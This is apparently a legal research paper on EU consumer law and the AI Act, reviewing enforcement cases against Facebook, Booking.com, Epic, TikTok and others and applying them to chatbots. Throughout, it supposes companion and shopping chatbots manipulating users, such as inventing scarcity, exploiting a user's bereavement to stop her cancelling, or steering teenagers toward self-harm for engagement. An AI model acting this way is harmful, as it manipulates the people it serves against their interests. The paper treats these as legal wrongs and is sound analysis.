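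One infringement was misleading, because Facebook did not tell people clearly when they signed up that it would use their data commercially. The other was aggressive. Facebook had switched on, for every user, a setting called "Piattaforma attiva" (active platform), which governed the exchange of data between Facebook and other websites and apps. AGCM's *Facebook fined 10 million Euros by the ICA for unfair commercial practices* (2018) describes this preselection of the broadest consent as undue influence, because users' data moved "unconsciously and automatically" between the companies. Users who tried to limit their consent faced significant restrictions on what they could do, and the AGCM thought this discouraged them from changing the setting.

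The AGCM's theory therefore combined an unnoticed default with a penalty for changing it. The authority relied mainly on the design of the settings as evidence and did not need anyone to testify that they felt pressured.

In January 2020 the regional administrative court in Rome upheld the finding on misleading information but annulled the one on aggressive practices, which removed half of the fine. Its main reason was that the AGCM had misunderstood how the setting worked. Leaving the platform switched on only made an exchange of data possible. No data was sent until the user had gone to another website or app, chosen to connect it to Facebook and decided which data to share. Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (2021), left both parts of the ruling in place.

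The judges found that this preset choice did not take the decision away from the user, who still had to make it later. They did not rule that a preset choice can never be undue influence. The Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in *Orange Polska*, where an earlier opportunity to read the terms could mean that the courier's visit was not aggressive. In *Wind Tre*, by contrast, the buyers of the SIM cards could incur charges before anyone asked them anything. An authority that objects to a default should therefore establish what happens to consumers before they first have a real choice.

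The finding on misleading information also matters for chatbots. Facebook had argued that consumer law did not apply to a service for which nobody pays. The Italian courts disagreed because users' data has economic value for the company. *Data economy, privacy e diritto del consumo* (Casalini, 2022) discusses the Council of State's judgment as part of a wider trend towards treating personal data as an asset. The operator of a free companion chatbot that earns money from what its users reveal therefore cannot safely assume that the UCPD does not apply. Facebook later failed to comply with the order on misleading information, and the AGCM fined it another €7 million. In 2024, the AGCM issued a decision on the same subject against Meta, Facebook's parent company. *Pratiche commerciali scorrette per illecito trattamento dei dati personali* (Rumi, 2025) analyses this decision together with the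 one from 2018.

The closest chatbot counterpart to the Facebook case is a companion app with a preset option to share conversations with advertisers. The facts are very similar, but the case is a poor precedent for calling the option aggressive if the app asks again before sharing any data. If the app shares conversations from the first message onwards, its operator cannot use Facebook's defence. A shopping assistant that adds insurance to the basket, shows the new total and asks for confirmation is probably in Facebook's position under Article 8. However, a separate EU directive entitles customers to a refund of extras that a trader sold them through a preset option.

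### Urgency messages on Booking.com

The Hungarian competition authority, the GVH, had more success with messages that people could see. It opened a case against Booking.com in 2018 and fined the company HUF 2.5 billion, about €7 million, in April 2020. Bird & Bird's *Relentless crackdown on unfair trading practices against consumers in Hungary* calls this the largest single fine in the GVH's history. The GVH's fines for unfair practices had already been rising for some time. According to Portfolio's *Hungary slaps record fine of EUR 7 million on Booking.com* (2020), its consumer protection fines in 2019 exceeded its fines for cartels.

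The GVH found three infringements by Booking.com, including a misleading promise of free cancellation. The most relevant here involved messages shown while people were comparing rooms, such as "32 more people are also watching". The GVH concluded that Booking.com had put undue psychological pressure on consumers to book early, and it prohibited these "aggressive sales methods".

A few months later the authority reached a similar conclusion about Szallas.hu, a Hungarian booking site. Messages on the site stated that 38 people were looking at a property or that only two rooms were left. GVH's *The Competition Authority obliged Szallas.hu to make commitments favourable to consumers* (2020) attributes the psychological pressure to how the messages appeared. The authority required the company to implement a package of measures.

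This explanation matters because a message about scarcity can be true. If only two rooms are left, a site that says so misleads nobody, and an authority that relied on the rules on misleading practices would lose. Under the GVH's reasoning, it can still object to the accumulation and timing of such messages. The reasoning is also compatible with *Orange Polska*, because a message that 32 other people are looking at the room implies, like the courier's warning about worse terms, that the customer will be worse off for waiting. However, a banner is easier to ignore than a courier, so the GVH applied the idea to a milder case than the Court had in mind.

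GVH's *The company continued its illegal commercial practices* reports that a court has nevertheless since upheld the infringement findings on their merits. It also describes a follow-up investigation, in which the authority found that Booking.com had reduced its urgent messages but was still using some that could exert psychological pressure. The company had to pay a further HUF 382.5 million in 2024, and the GVH later opened another investigation into it.

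A shopping chatbot that tells a hesitant customer that several other people are about to buy the last pair of shoes closely resembles Booking.com's messages. The chatbot's version is probably worse, because Booking.com showed its messages to everyone, while the chatbot can time its warning to the customer's hesitation. If the language model made up the other buyers, the message is also misleading.

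The follow-up case suggests that an authority would do better to prohibit a chatbot from creating urgency, and require the company to test for this, than to prohibit particular sentences. A company can delete a banner, but a chatbot that has learned to create urgency may do so in phrases that no order has listed.

### Timers and appeals to children in Fortnite

In May 2024 the Dutch consumer and market authority, the ACM, fined Epic Games €1,125,000 for how it treated children in the Item Shop of its game Fortnite. The game is free to play, and Epic earns money by selling costumes and other cosmetic items in the shop.

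The simplest part of the case concerned advertisements in the game that urged players to "Get it now" or "Buy now". Because Fortnite appeals to children, the ACM treated these phrases as direct exhortations to children to buy, which the UCPD's blacklist prohibits in all circumstances. The ACM therefore did not need to prove power, pressure or an effect on a consumer's decision. It imposed a fine of €562,500 for the phrases.

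The ACM dealt with the countdown timers differently. According to Stibbe's *Game over for dark patterns?*, a 24-hour timer suggested that certain items would soon be gone, although they remained available. The ACM considered this misleading and fined Epic another €562,500. This was easy to prove, since an official only had to check the shop after the timer reached zero. Because the urgency was false, the ACM could treat it as misleading without showing that it pressured anyone, whereas the Hungarian authority had to challenge the same kind of sales technique as pressure because the urgency there may well have been real.

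Stibbe counts three violations. The third was the design of the shop as a whole, which in the ACM's view exploited children's tendency to buy on impulse and their fear of missing out. The ACM treated that as a lack of professional diligence. The fines for the other two violations make up the full amount Epic was fined, so this finding added nothing to the total. It may still be the most useful of the three for later cases, because it covers a design in which each element might be lawful on its own.

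Epic disputed the decision, and MMOBomb's *Netherlands Fines Epic Games Over €1 Million For "Exploiting" Children* reported that the company would appeal. The finding about the phrases looks the hardest to overturn, because Epic would have to argue either that "Buy now" is not an exhortation or that it was not aimed at children.

A chatbot character in a children's game that tells the player to buy a new outfit is in the same position as Epic's advertisements. The analogy is weaker if the character only says it would love to have the outfit, or looks sad in the old one. A hint like this may work better on a child than an instruction, but it is not obviously a *direct* exhortation. The authority would then have to rely on undue influence or on professional diligence. It would also have to show that the chatbot was addressing children, which is easier with a cartoon companion than with a general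 assistant that some children happen to use.

### Harmful recommendations on TikTok

In March 2024 the AGCM fined TikTok €10 million over the "French scar" challenge, in which young people pinched their cheeks until they bruised and posted the results. On safety, the authority found that the videos could endanger users, especially minors and vulnerable people, and that TikTok had not done enough to stop them from spreading, according to a summary by the consumer organisation Euroconsumers, *TikTok fined for not adequately protecting minors* (2024). The AGCM (2024) said that the company had guidelines but applied them without properly considering that adolescents find it harder to distinguish reality from fiction and tend to copy their group.

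The other part concerns the recommendation system, which profiles users and selects videos for them to increase the time they spend on the platform and its advertising revenue. The AGCM concluded that this causes "undue conditioning" of users and stimulates them to use the platform more and more. The phrase literally translates *indebito condizionamento*, the Italian Consumer Code's term for undue influence.

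With this conclusion, the AGCM went much further than the GVH or the ACM. A teenager who scrolls through recommended videos usually feels no pressure and may well be enjoying herself. The AGCM in effect sided with Esposito and Ferreira, who argue that influence need not feel like pressure to be undue. It had already done so in the Facebook case, with its remark about data moving without users being aware of it. The Italian courts rejected that finding because of how the setting worked, so they did not have to decide whether undue influence must feel like pressure. But the AGCM's conclusion is hard to reconcile with *Orange Polska*, and spending more time on a free app may not be a transactional decision.

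The safety part of the decision is easier to defend. A company that knows its audience includes many adolescents and does not adapt its controls to them can fall short of professional diligence even if it puts no pressure on anyone.

TikTok disagreed with the decision. A spokesperson quoted in ANSA's *TikTok 'disagrees' with Antitrust decision* (2024) said that people in Italy had searched for the challenge only about 100 times a day before the investigation began. This figure is a weak response to the complaint, because a recommendation system shows videos to people who have never searched for them.

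The nearest chatbot equivalent is a companion that keeps steering a teenager back to dieting or self-harm because those conversations last longest. The TikTok decision is a good precedent for applying professional diligence to this case. The companion's operator is in one way worse placed than TikTok was, because its own system writes the harmful messages and no other user can share the blame. The decision remains a weak precedent for undue influence until a court confirms the AGCM's broad reading.

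### Activision Blizzard's mobile games

The AGCM's most recent proceedings involve almost every technique from the earlier cases. On 16 January 2026 it announced two investigations into Activision Blizzard, a games company owned by Microsoft, over *Diablo Immortal* and *Call of Duty Mobile*. Both games are free to play and sell items to players. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority launches two investigations into gaming company Activision Blizzard* lists the suspected practices, which it describes as misleading and aggressive:

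- repeated prompts not to miss rewards, during play and outside it, including push notifications;
- urgent invitations to buy items before they become unavailable;
- a virtual currency, sold in bundles, that makes it difficult to see what things cost;
- parental controls that by default let minors buy items, play for as long as they like and interact with other players;
- a registration process that leads people to accept every use of their data because they think they have to.

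The authority is also looking into how players give up contractual rights, such as the right to withdraw from a purchase, and into the company's power to block accounts on which people may have spent a lot of money. The power to block accounts is relevant to the previous section's question about where a trader's position of power comes from, because a player who could lose years of purchases depends on the company in a way that a visitor to a booking site does not.

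The AGCM's allegation about parental controls appears stronger than its failed case against Facebook, and the authority may have learned from that defeat. Both cases treat a default setting as aggressive, but Facebook won because users made a real choice later on. The AGCM stresses that Activision Blizzard's settings take effect without any involvement by a parent or guardian. If this is correct, the child reaches the shop without any decision by the adult who should have made it.

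It has also invoked professional diligence from the start, referring to the care required in a sector where people are at risk of addiction. This reasoning is not specific to games, so an authority could also argue that a company selling simulated friendship must take particular care with users who become dependent on it, although no decision has yet established such a duty.

On 30 September 2026, the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network, through which national consumer authorities and the European Commission work on cross-border cases, announced coordinated action against games companies. Tagliaferri's *Activision e Ubisoft tra le 10 compagnie che l'UE vuole stangare* names ten of them, including Activision Blizzard, and reports that the AGCM is leading the action. The network had published principles on in-game currencies in March 2025. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *Video Games Europe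 hits back at EU watchdog* (2026), it found that many companies had made no substantive changes since then. The network's concerns include loot boxes, manipulative design and direct exhortations to children.

Two industry associations replied the next day that the network had misinterpreted the law. They deny that in-game currency is a "digital representation of value", citing a Court of Justice ruling on the currency in the game *RuneScape*. They have offered six commitments, including clearer prices in real money, parental controls and refunds for purchases minors made without permission, but only if the authorities resolve the legal uncertainty. Their objection concerns currencies and prices, so even if they are right, it does not answer the complaints about repeated prompts or preset parental controls.

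As of October 2026 the AGCM had not reached a decision, so everything in the list above was still an allegation. Euronews' *Italy probes gaming giant Activision Blizzard over in-game spending by children* (2026) reported that month that the AGCM was examining whether the practices in the two games amounted to a "widespread infringement" of EU consumer law, meaning one that harms consumers in several member states. Parlons Jeux's *L'Union européenne enquête sur dix entreprises du jeu vidéo* quotes the authority as saying that the coordinated action gives its national investigations a broader context.

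Companion apps can nevertheless use very similar practices. An app can be free to start, notify the user each evening that the character is waiting, offer a discount that ends at midnight and charge for messages in gems that the user buys in packs. If the AGCM finds against Activision Blizzard and the courts uphold the decision, an authority could apply nearly all of its reasoning to such an app. Until then, the case mainly shows what the AGCM is likely to investigate.

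### What persuaded the authorities

A finding of aggression is safest when it rests on words the trader showed the consumer. "Buy now" and the count of other people viewing a room needed little interpretation, and the Hungarian finding has survived court review. The more the influence comes from settings, rankings and recommendations rather than messages, the more the authority has to explain, and the only case an authority lost outright was of this kind. Chatbots work mainly through messages, so a complaint about what a chatbot wrote should be easier to win than one about how its operator arranged the app around it.

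The cases so far give limited support for treating repetition as aggressive, although persistence is one of the factors in Article 9. The AGCM puts repeated prompts near the top of its concerns about Activision Blizzard, but that case is undecided. In the TikTok decision, the repetition consisted of videos that served the platform's advertising business, rather than requests to buy anything. A chatbot that asks the same customer to upgrade ten times would probably be a clearer example of persistence than either case.

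Almost all the authorities combined aggression with misleading information or professional diligence, so at least part of a case could survive if the finding of aggression failed. The AGCM kept half of its fine against Facebook because it had also made a finding on misleading information, and the ACM would still have a case against Epic if a court disagreed with it about the phrases. An authority investigating a companion chatbot would be wise to combine grounds in the same way. The character's plea not to cancel might be undue influence, a false statement about what happens to the user's data after cancelling would be misleading, and failing to test the character for manipulative replies could show a lack of professional diligence.

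Evidence about chatbots will be harder to collect. Anybody could take a screenshot of Booking.com's messages or check whether an item in Fortnite was still for sale after the timer ran out. A chatbot may write a different message for each user, and the company can say that the worst examples were rare accidents. To answer that, the authority would want a large sample of conversations and any tests the company ran to compare how well different replies retained subscribers. It would also need people who understand how the system produces its replies. The AGCM lost the most important part of its Facebook case because it got the mechanism wrong.

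## Choosing the benchmark: the average consumer

When a companion chatbot makes the same plea to two users who want to cancel, one may cancel anyway and the other may pay for another year. An authority must therefore decide whose reaction counts before it can call the plea aggressive. Under the UCPD, the benchmark is usually the average consumer, who appears in the general clause and in the tests for misleading and aggressive practices. This consumer is hypothetical, so a judge or official has to work out how they would react. The Court of Justice has explained how much evidence this requires and how sensible the average consumer is presumed to be.

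### From egg boxes to recital 18

The Court set out the test in *Gut Springenheide GmbH and Rudolf Tusky* (1998), which concerned a German company that sold eggs as "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs". Six kinds of cereal made up 60% of the hens' feed, and a slip of paper in each pack praised the effect of this feed on the eggs. The local food office told the company to remove the description and the slip. An appeal court sided with the office because it thought a significant proportion of buyers would believe that the hens ate only the six cereals. The company objected that the court had no expert opinion to prove this.

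The German Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether judges had to find out what real buyers expect, with a survey if necessary, or apply an objective idea of a buyer as a matter of law. It also asked whether, if real expectations mattered, one could set the percentage of buyers that a description had to mislead.

The Court preferred the objective approach. A national court must ask what the description would lead an average consumer to expect, meaning one who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The Court had decided several such cases without an expert's report or an opinion poll, and it thought national courts should generally be able to do the same. A judge who finds a case particularly difficult may still order a poll or a report as guidance, if national law allows it, and may then decide what percentage of misled buyers would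 justify a ban. In a 2000 judgment about a misleading product name (C-220/98), the Court again relied on the average consumer's presumed expectations and left open the option of a survey.

The average consumer standard began as a compromise between protecting consumers and letting goods move freely between member states. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace it to the 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment, in which the Court preferred informing consumers to banning products. Goods could hardly move freely if a country could ban a foreign product whenever the most careless shoppers might misread its label. The standard sets how careless consumers can be and still have the law's protection, a limit that no survey can measure.

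The legislature wrote the formula into recital 18 of the UCPD, with a reference to proportionality and to social, cultural and linguistic factors. The recital adds that the test is not statistical, and that national courts and authorities must use their own judgement to determine the typical reaction in a given case. The percentages of *Gut Springenheide* therefore matter little. If a survey finds that 30% of subscribers would give in to a companion's plea, the figure may help a judge, but no threshold makes the plea unlawful. An authority can still succeed if most people resisted, but showing that a few gave in does not prove its case.

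*Who is the average consumer* (2024), a post on the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law, concludes that judges are ultimately deciding how much protection consumers should have. This seems right, but it makes the outcome of new kinds of cases, such as those about chatbots, hard to predict.

### How rational the average consumer is

In *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024), a national court asked for the first time whether the benchmark should take account of what psychologists and economists have learned about bad decisions. Between January 2015 and July 2018, the Italian bank Compass Banca offered personal loans together with insurance against events with no necessary link to the loan, such as illness. Customers could take the loan without the insurance, but customers who bought both signed the two contracts at the same time.

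The AGCM, the Italian authority that had fined Facebook, opened an investigation in September 2018. The bank offered to let every customer cancel the insurance without affecting the loan. It refused to leave seven days between signing the loan and signing the insurance, which it considered disproportionate, and unfair because its competitors would not have to do the same. It later offered to contact customers after seven days to ask whether they still wanted the policy, and to pay the premium for that week itself. The AGCM rejected this too. In November 2019 it found that the bank's forced combination of the loan and the insurance was an aggressive practice, and fined the bank €4.7 million.

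The bank lost in the regional court and appealed to the Council of State, arguing that the AGCM had condemned it simply for selling two products together. The Council of State had doubts about the average-consumer benchmark. If the average consumer is *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational decision-maker of neoclassical economics, the way a bank presents its offers hardly matters. According to the theory of bounded rationality, however, people can absorb and process only limited information, and their choices change with the way a trader presents the options, an effect economists call framing. A borrower who sees a loan and an insurance policy side by side may assume that one requires the other. The Council of State asked whether the definition of the average consumer should reflect these findings, and whether the risk of such influence in modern markets called for more protection.

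In the case, the *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* (Emiliou, 2024) rejected *homo economicus*. Emiliou reasoned that "reasonably" well-informed does not mean perfectly informed, and that the legislature would not have needed the directive if consumers always acted rationally. The bank had argued that the UCPD's separate rule for vulnerable groups implied that everybody else could look after themselves. Emiliou disagreed because special protection for some people does not make the rest invulnerable. In his view, the average consumer can be rational in one situation and have bounded rationality in another. He mentioned products that people tend to buy compulsively or under emotional stress, a description that fits much of what companion apps sell.

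The Court reached a similar conclusion more cautiously. It kept the established definition and mentioned *homo economicus* only when restating the question. It then explained that both halves of the definition allow for consumers' weaknesses. "Well-informed" refers to what any consumer can be presumed to know, not to the details of the transaction, which the trader has to supply. And a consumer can be "reasonably observant and circumspect" and still be influenced by cognitive biases. The Court cited earlier judgments accepting that the average consumer can be deceived, pays more attention to some products than to others, and may lack the technical knowledge to understand an offer fully.

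The Court also described the benchmark as objective, so it does not depend on what the person concerned knew, and a consumer who is less careful or more careful than the benchmark does not meet it. The Court excluded from the prohibition practices that could mislead only a very credulous or naive person, and it did not treat every risk of bias as distortion. It must be established that, in the particular circumstances, the practice is "of such a kind as to affect the consent" of a reasonably careful person, to such an extent that it materially distorts their behaviour.

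An authority investigating a shopping assistant therefore has to show that the assistant's remark about the last pair of shoes could sway a reasonably careful customer in that conversation. The general finding that people overvalue scarce goods is not enough, but experiments on how users react may help. The trader can no longer argue that a reasonable person is by definition immune to such remarks.

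### The combined offer and time to reflect

The rest of the judgment shows that a practice can involve a bias without being aggressive. The blacklist does not mention combined offers, so presenting a loan and unrelated insurance together is not automatically unfair. The Court also held that the practice is not aggressive solely because the bank presents the offers together and leaves no time between the signatures. Such a practice does not in itself involve acts of pressure, even if it is likely to create a framing bias.

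This bears on the dispute over whether influence that nobody feels can be undue influence. The Court accepted, for the sake of argument, that customers might wrongly believe they had to buy the insurance, but still found that the presentation alone did not amount to pressure. That strengthens Hacker's view that undue influence requires something the consumer notices. But the Court also repeated, from *Orange Polska*, that the conduct may either make the average consumer uncomfortable or disturb their thinking, which favours Esposito and Ferreira's opposing view. Exploiting a bias does not in itself amount to pressure, but a trader may apply pressure by confusing the consumer.

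Emiliou would have given framing more weight. He regarded it as one of the "features" that an authority must consider under Article 8, especially when the customer is under economic pressure or the product is complex. His view is compatible with the judgment, since the Court ruled only on framing by itself. A chatbot that lists a subscription and an add-on in the same message does what the bank did. If it also has evidence from the conversation that the customer urgently needs the subscription, and answers every question about the price by returning to the add-on, the authority can rely on more than framing.

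The Court also said that, even without pressure, the bank's practice could be misleading if customers came away with a false idea of whether they needed the insurance. A trader that makes two offers together may have to give extra information so that customers do not assume the offers are linked. The bank maintained that it had told customers the insurance was separate and had given them the documents. The Court left the question to the Italian judges. Likewise, if an assistant arranges its replies so that an optional service looks compulsory, the authority will usually do better to call this misleading than aggressive.

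On the seven-day waiting period, the Court distinguished between a rule made in advance and a remedy for a proven infringement. An authority cannot impose a general waiting period on everyone who sells loans with insurance unless national legislation expressly provides for it. Member states can adopt such legislation because the UCPD lets them be stricter in financial services. In most other sectors it does not, so a national rule requiring every companion app to make customers wait before upgrading would probably conflict with the directive.

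Once an authority has found a particular trader's practice unfair, it may order a reasonable period for reflection. It must first check that no equally effective measure would restrict the trader's business less. The operator of a companion app that sells upgrades during distressing conversations could argue that it need only stop the character from making offers then. The authority would then have to explain why that was not enough, for example because the operator could not reliably recognise those conversations.

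### How much the judgment changed

Commentators disagree about the importance of the ruling on biases. According to *Who is the average consumer*, some say the decision contains nothing new, because EU law never equated the average consumer with *homo economicus*, while others call it a victory for behavioural economics. *Balancing rationality and reality*, a post on the blog of GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, takes a middle position, that the ruling brings closer scrutiny of modern marketing but is not a revolution.

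Hinrichs and De Hert call the ruling a cautious update. They see it as new that the Court recognised cognitive biases in general terms, since its earlier concessions to human weakness had come from trade mark and food cases. In *Teekanne*, for example, the Court accepted that a picture on the packaging might mislead people even when the list of ingredients was correct. Hinrichs and De Hert still think the threshold is high, and they expect national courts to disagree about when a distortion is "duly established". Luzak (2025), in *European "consumer" notion*, also wants to see how national courts apply the ruling.

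The threshold may be slightly lower than Hinrichs and De Hert suggest. They write that a court must establish that behaviour *is* materially distorted, but the Court asked whether the practice is of a kind to have that effect, which agrees with the UCPD's rule that a likely distortion is enough. Their worry about divergence is harder to dismiss. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, welcomes the reference to biases but criticises the Court for introducing a wider category of "constraints" on decision-making without explaining it. It is therefore unclear whether loneliness, tiredness or grief would count as constraints, and the answer could decide a case about a companion chatbot.

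Some critics wanted a different benchmark because they regard everyone as vulnerable in digital markets, where companies can design interfaces that find or even create weaknesses. Hinrichs and De Hert note that the Court took up neither this idea nor the Italian court's suggestion that modern markets call for greater protection. The criticism has some force for chatbots, but a judge cannot adopt the critics' benchmark without giving up the directive's distinction between average consumers and vulnerable groups, which the legislature chose to include.

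The Court's ruling is probably best described as removing a defence. Before 2024, a trader could plausibly argue that a reasonably circumspect person sees through framing, flattery or a hint of scarcity. Whether such a person does so is now a question of degree and evidence. This is a smaller change than replacing the average consumer benchmark, but it may be the one that matters for chatbots, because they influence consumers almost entirely through words.

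### A wrong date for one subscriber

An operator who accepts all this still cannot argue that a single conversation is not a "practice", because the Court ruled out that argument in *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015). Mr Szabó, a Hungarian cable television subscriber, wanted to leave UPC and asked which period his last annual invoice covered. UPC mistyped the month and told him that the period ended on 10 February 2011 instead of 10 January. Mr Szabó asked UPC to end his contract on the February date. UPC then billed him 5,243 forints for the period up to 14 February, although he already had to pay another provider.

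The consumer inspectorate fined UPC 25,000 forints. A Budapest court annulled the fine because it thought that UPC had made an isolated clerical error with one client, had not intended to mislead him, and that he could have found the right date elsewhere. The Hungarian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether giving a single consumer false information can be a commercial practice.

The Court answered that it can, because the directive defines commercial practices very broadly and includes service after the sale. According to paragraph 60 of the judgment, which IPPT's *Communication of erroneous information to only one single consumer* (2015) reproduces, the answer to Mr Szabó "must be classified" as a misleading commercial practice even though it concerned only him. Lexgo's *ECJ further extends scope of unfair commercial practices directive* points out that the Court departed from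 its Advocate General's opinion. The law firm Freeths' *Franchise Bulletin* (2015) adds that neither the lack of intention nor the small sum made a difference.

In one of the closest precedents for chatbots, a customer asked about his own contract and received an individual answer that was wrong. If a support chatbot gave that answer today, its operator could not defend itself by showing that other customers had received the right one. The case concerned misleading information, but Articles 8 and 9 also use the term "commercial practice", so a single conversation in which a chatbot pressures a user can fall under them too.

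*UPC Magyarorszag* did not, however, replace the average consumer with Mr Szabó. Article 6 still refers to the average consumer, and the false date would have misled almost anyone in his position. The judgment establishes that a practice need reach only one person. The authority must still decide whose reaction to imagine, which becomes difficult when the trader's conduct would have affected this customer but perhaps not others.

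### When the message is written for one person

In the cases about eggs, insurance and hotel banners, the trader showed much the same message to different consumers. A court could therefore ask how a typical consumer would understand it. A chatbot may never send the same message twice, so there may be no typical exposure to assess.

A further problem is that a chatbot can tailor its messages to the person reading them. Suppose a woman tells her companion chatbot that her father died before she could say goodbye. Months later she starts to cancel her subscription, and the chatbot replies that this time, too, she is leaving without a goodbye. Most people would find the reply strange and carry on cancelling, but it works on her because it was written for her. The better a chatbot is at finding what moves a particular person, the less its messages may move anybody else, so a test based on the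 general public can miss the most effective manipulation.

Personalisation can be harmless. For example, a shopping assistant that stores a customer's shoe size writes messages that would be useless to other people. The question of which benchmark to apply arises only if something in the conversation might be pressure or manipulation.

### Paragraph 81 of the Guidelines

The European Commission addressed this problem for the AI Act in paragraph 81 of its Guidelines, starting with the familiar standard. When a system affects a group of people, an authority should examine the facts of the case and ask whether the technique is likely to appreciably impair the decision-making of an "average" individual within the targeted group.

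The Commission allows an exception when the average perspective is difficult or ineffective to apply, for instance because the manipulation is highly tailored or the system harms specific vulnerable groups. An authority may then *also* examine specific cases from the perspective of specific individuals. It assesses how far the system can undermine their autonomy and whether they have suffered, or are likely to suffer, significant harm. The word "also" suggests that the individual perspective supplements the average one rather than replacing it.

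The Commission bases this exception on the text of Article 5(1)(a), which bans distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". This is a good argument because the legislature could have written "the average person" but did not. However, it applies only to the AI Act. Articles 5 to 8 of the UCPD refer to the average consumer throughout, so nobody can use paragraph 81 to make the actual person the benchmark in consumer law, even though the Commission developed that paragraph from consumer law.

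One of the Commission's examples goes further than its general statement. Paragraph 84 describes a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise excessively without rest or water. The Commission considers the ban applicable if one can reasonably expect "certain users" to follow the advice and come to serious harm, and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions. The example does not mention the average user, who would presumably not follow the advice.

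However, paragraph 57 of the Guidelines recommends interpreting the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines in the AI Act. Letting an authority choose a more sensitive person whenever the average one "proves difficult" is not obviously narrow. A provider would also argue that it cannot anticipate how each user will react. The answer has to be that the individual perspective relaxes only one condition, and the authority must still prove a manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm.

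The same flexibility would be more troublesome under the UCPD because consumer law has no threshold of harm, so it relies on the average-consumer benchmark to filter out complaints from people who react unusually to ordinary selling. Without that filter, a trader could infringe Article 8 by sending a mild message to someone unusually easy to upset.

### Which benchmark suits a chatbot

The general average remains the natural choice when an operator has written the text or the instructions in advance. If every subscriber who clicks "cancel" receives the same farewell message, a judge can assess it much like a banner. This benchmark gives companies the most certainty, because they can test a message on ordinary users before releasing it. It is weakest for the reply about the missed goodbye, which would seem harmless to a judge who imagined a subscriber without the woman's history.

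A narrower average is available when a trader directs a practice at a particular group of consumers. Article 5(2) then refers to the average member of that group. Article 8 does not repeat this, but in *Compass Banca* the Court described Articles 6 to 8 as specifying how the criteria of Article 5(2) apply, so the group standard should carry over. It suits an operator that advertises its companion to recently divorced people or keeps a marketing segment for users who mention a death. The operator drew the boundaries of the group itself and can hardly complain if an authority uses them. (Groups that are particularly vulnerable have a rule of their own.)

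A language model might not sort users into segments, though. It responds to whatever the user has written, and an authority that tries to reconstruct the targeted group may end up describing bereaved users who regret not having said goodbye and have subscribed for several months. With enough detail, the description fits only one person, who is then also the group's average member. A court would probably not accept one person as a "group".

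Taking the actual person as the benchmark avoids the fiction and catches manipulation that the other two miss. However, it is less predictable for the provider, and it invites hindsight, because someone who regrets a decision may sincerely believe that the chatbot caused it. Under the AI Act, the loss of predictability seems acceptable for tailored messages, for the reasons already given. Under the UCPD, the actual person cannot be the benchmark, because the Court has described the benchmark as objective.

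An authority can still place the average consumer in the actual user's situation, because Article 8 requires it to judge a practice in its factual context, with all its features and circumstances. Paragraph 80 of the Guidelines likewise says that authorities investigate the specific facts of the case and evaluate the effect on the average consumer in the abstract. An authority would therefore ask how a reasonably careful person would react to the reply about the goodbye if they had lost a parent in this way, had told the character about it and had talked to it every day for months. The same approach applies to Mr Szabó's case, since the false date could mislead only someone who had asked for it and wanted to cancel.

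This approach requires the authority to distinguish a person's circumstances, which it includes, from their temperament, which it leaves out. Bereavement and the content of earlier conversations are circumstances, unusual gullibility is temperament, and loneliness could be either. An attachment that the chatbot encouraged should count as a circumstance because it results from the trader's conduct, and a trader should not benefit from arguing that only an unusually attached person would have given in. Operators could reply that an average consumer with enough added circumstances is no longer average. But the UCPD's factor on misfortune already concerns events in a particular consumer's life, and in *Compass Banca* the Court insisted on "the particular circumstances of a specific situation".

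For a complaint about a whole system, an authority could instead treat the method of personalisation as the practice. Messages differ between users, but the method of searching for each user's weak point may be the same. The authority would then ask whether an average subscriber would be likely to decide differently if he received messages adapted to him. He may not care about a missed goodbye, but the system would then try another appeal. The UCPD's definition of a commercial practice includes a "course of conduct", which is wide enough to cover such a method. The Court has not yet ruled on this argument, and the authority would need good evidence of how the system adapts. The advantage of the argument is that it keeps the average consumer as the benchmark but removes the operator's best defence, which is that no average consumer ever saw the message.

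## Deciding who counts as vulnerable

Some users are less able than others to resist a chatbot's pressure, and this can matter under three provisions of EU law. Article 5(3) of the UCPD replaces the average consumer with the average member of a vulnerable group. Article 9(c) of the same directive makes exploiting a misfortune a factor in finding undue influence. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities and cause significant harm. Because the provisions describe vulnerability so differently, an adult who tells a chatbot about a recent death fits only Article 9(c) well.

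### The vulnerable group in Article 5(3)

Article 5(3) applies to a practice that is likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group of consumers. Its members must be particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, in a way that the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee. The authority then asks how the average member of that group would react.

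*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule as covering practices that traders specifically target at vulnerable consumers. The text is wider, because it is enough that the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. A company whose companion app is popular with fourteen-year-olds cannot escape Article 5(3) by showing that it advertises only to adults. If a manipulative message also works on the average consumer, the authority does not need Article 5(3), so the word "only" in the rule is less of an obstacle than it looks.

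Meeting these conditions changes only the point of view from which a practice is judged. Helberger and colleagues explain that aiming a message at vulnerable people is not unfair in itself and does not oblige the trader to give them extra information. They consider the rule's practical role extremely limited, and cite doubts about whether it matters at all for misleading and aggressive practices, because Articles 6 to 8 mention only the average consumer. These doubts are probably overstated, because *Compass Banca* ties those articles to the general clause, which includes Article 5(3).

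Scholars disagree about whether infirmity, age and credulity are the only characteristics that can make a consumer vulnerable. Article 5(3) of the UCPD lists only these three, but recital 19 introduces them with "such as". The Commission favours treating the list as open. Its 2021 guidance calls vulnerability "dynamic and situational", according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin (2022). *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, a report by Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) for the think tank CERRE, quotes a 2024 Commission evaluation that goes further by including a consumer's psychological profile and mood.

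Treating mood as a source of vulnerability is hard to reconcile with the rest of the provision. A "clearly identifiable group" suggests people whom a trader could recognise in advance, and nobody can predict who will be in a low mood at a given time. A court that accepted the open reading would find it easier to add a lasting condition, such as a gambling addiction, than mood.

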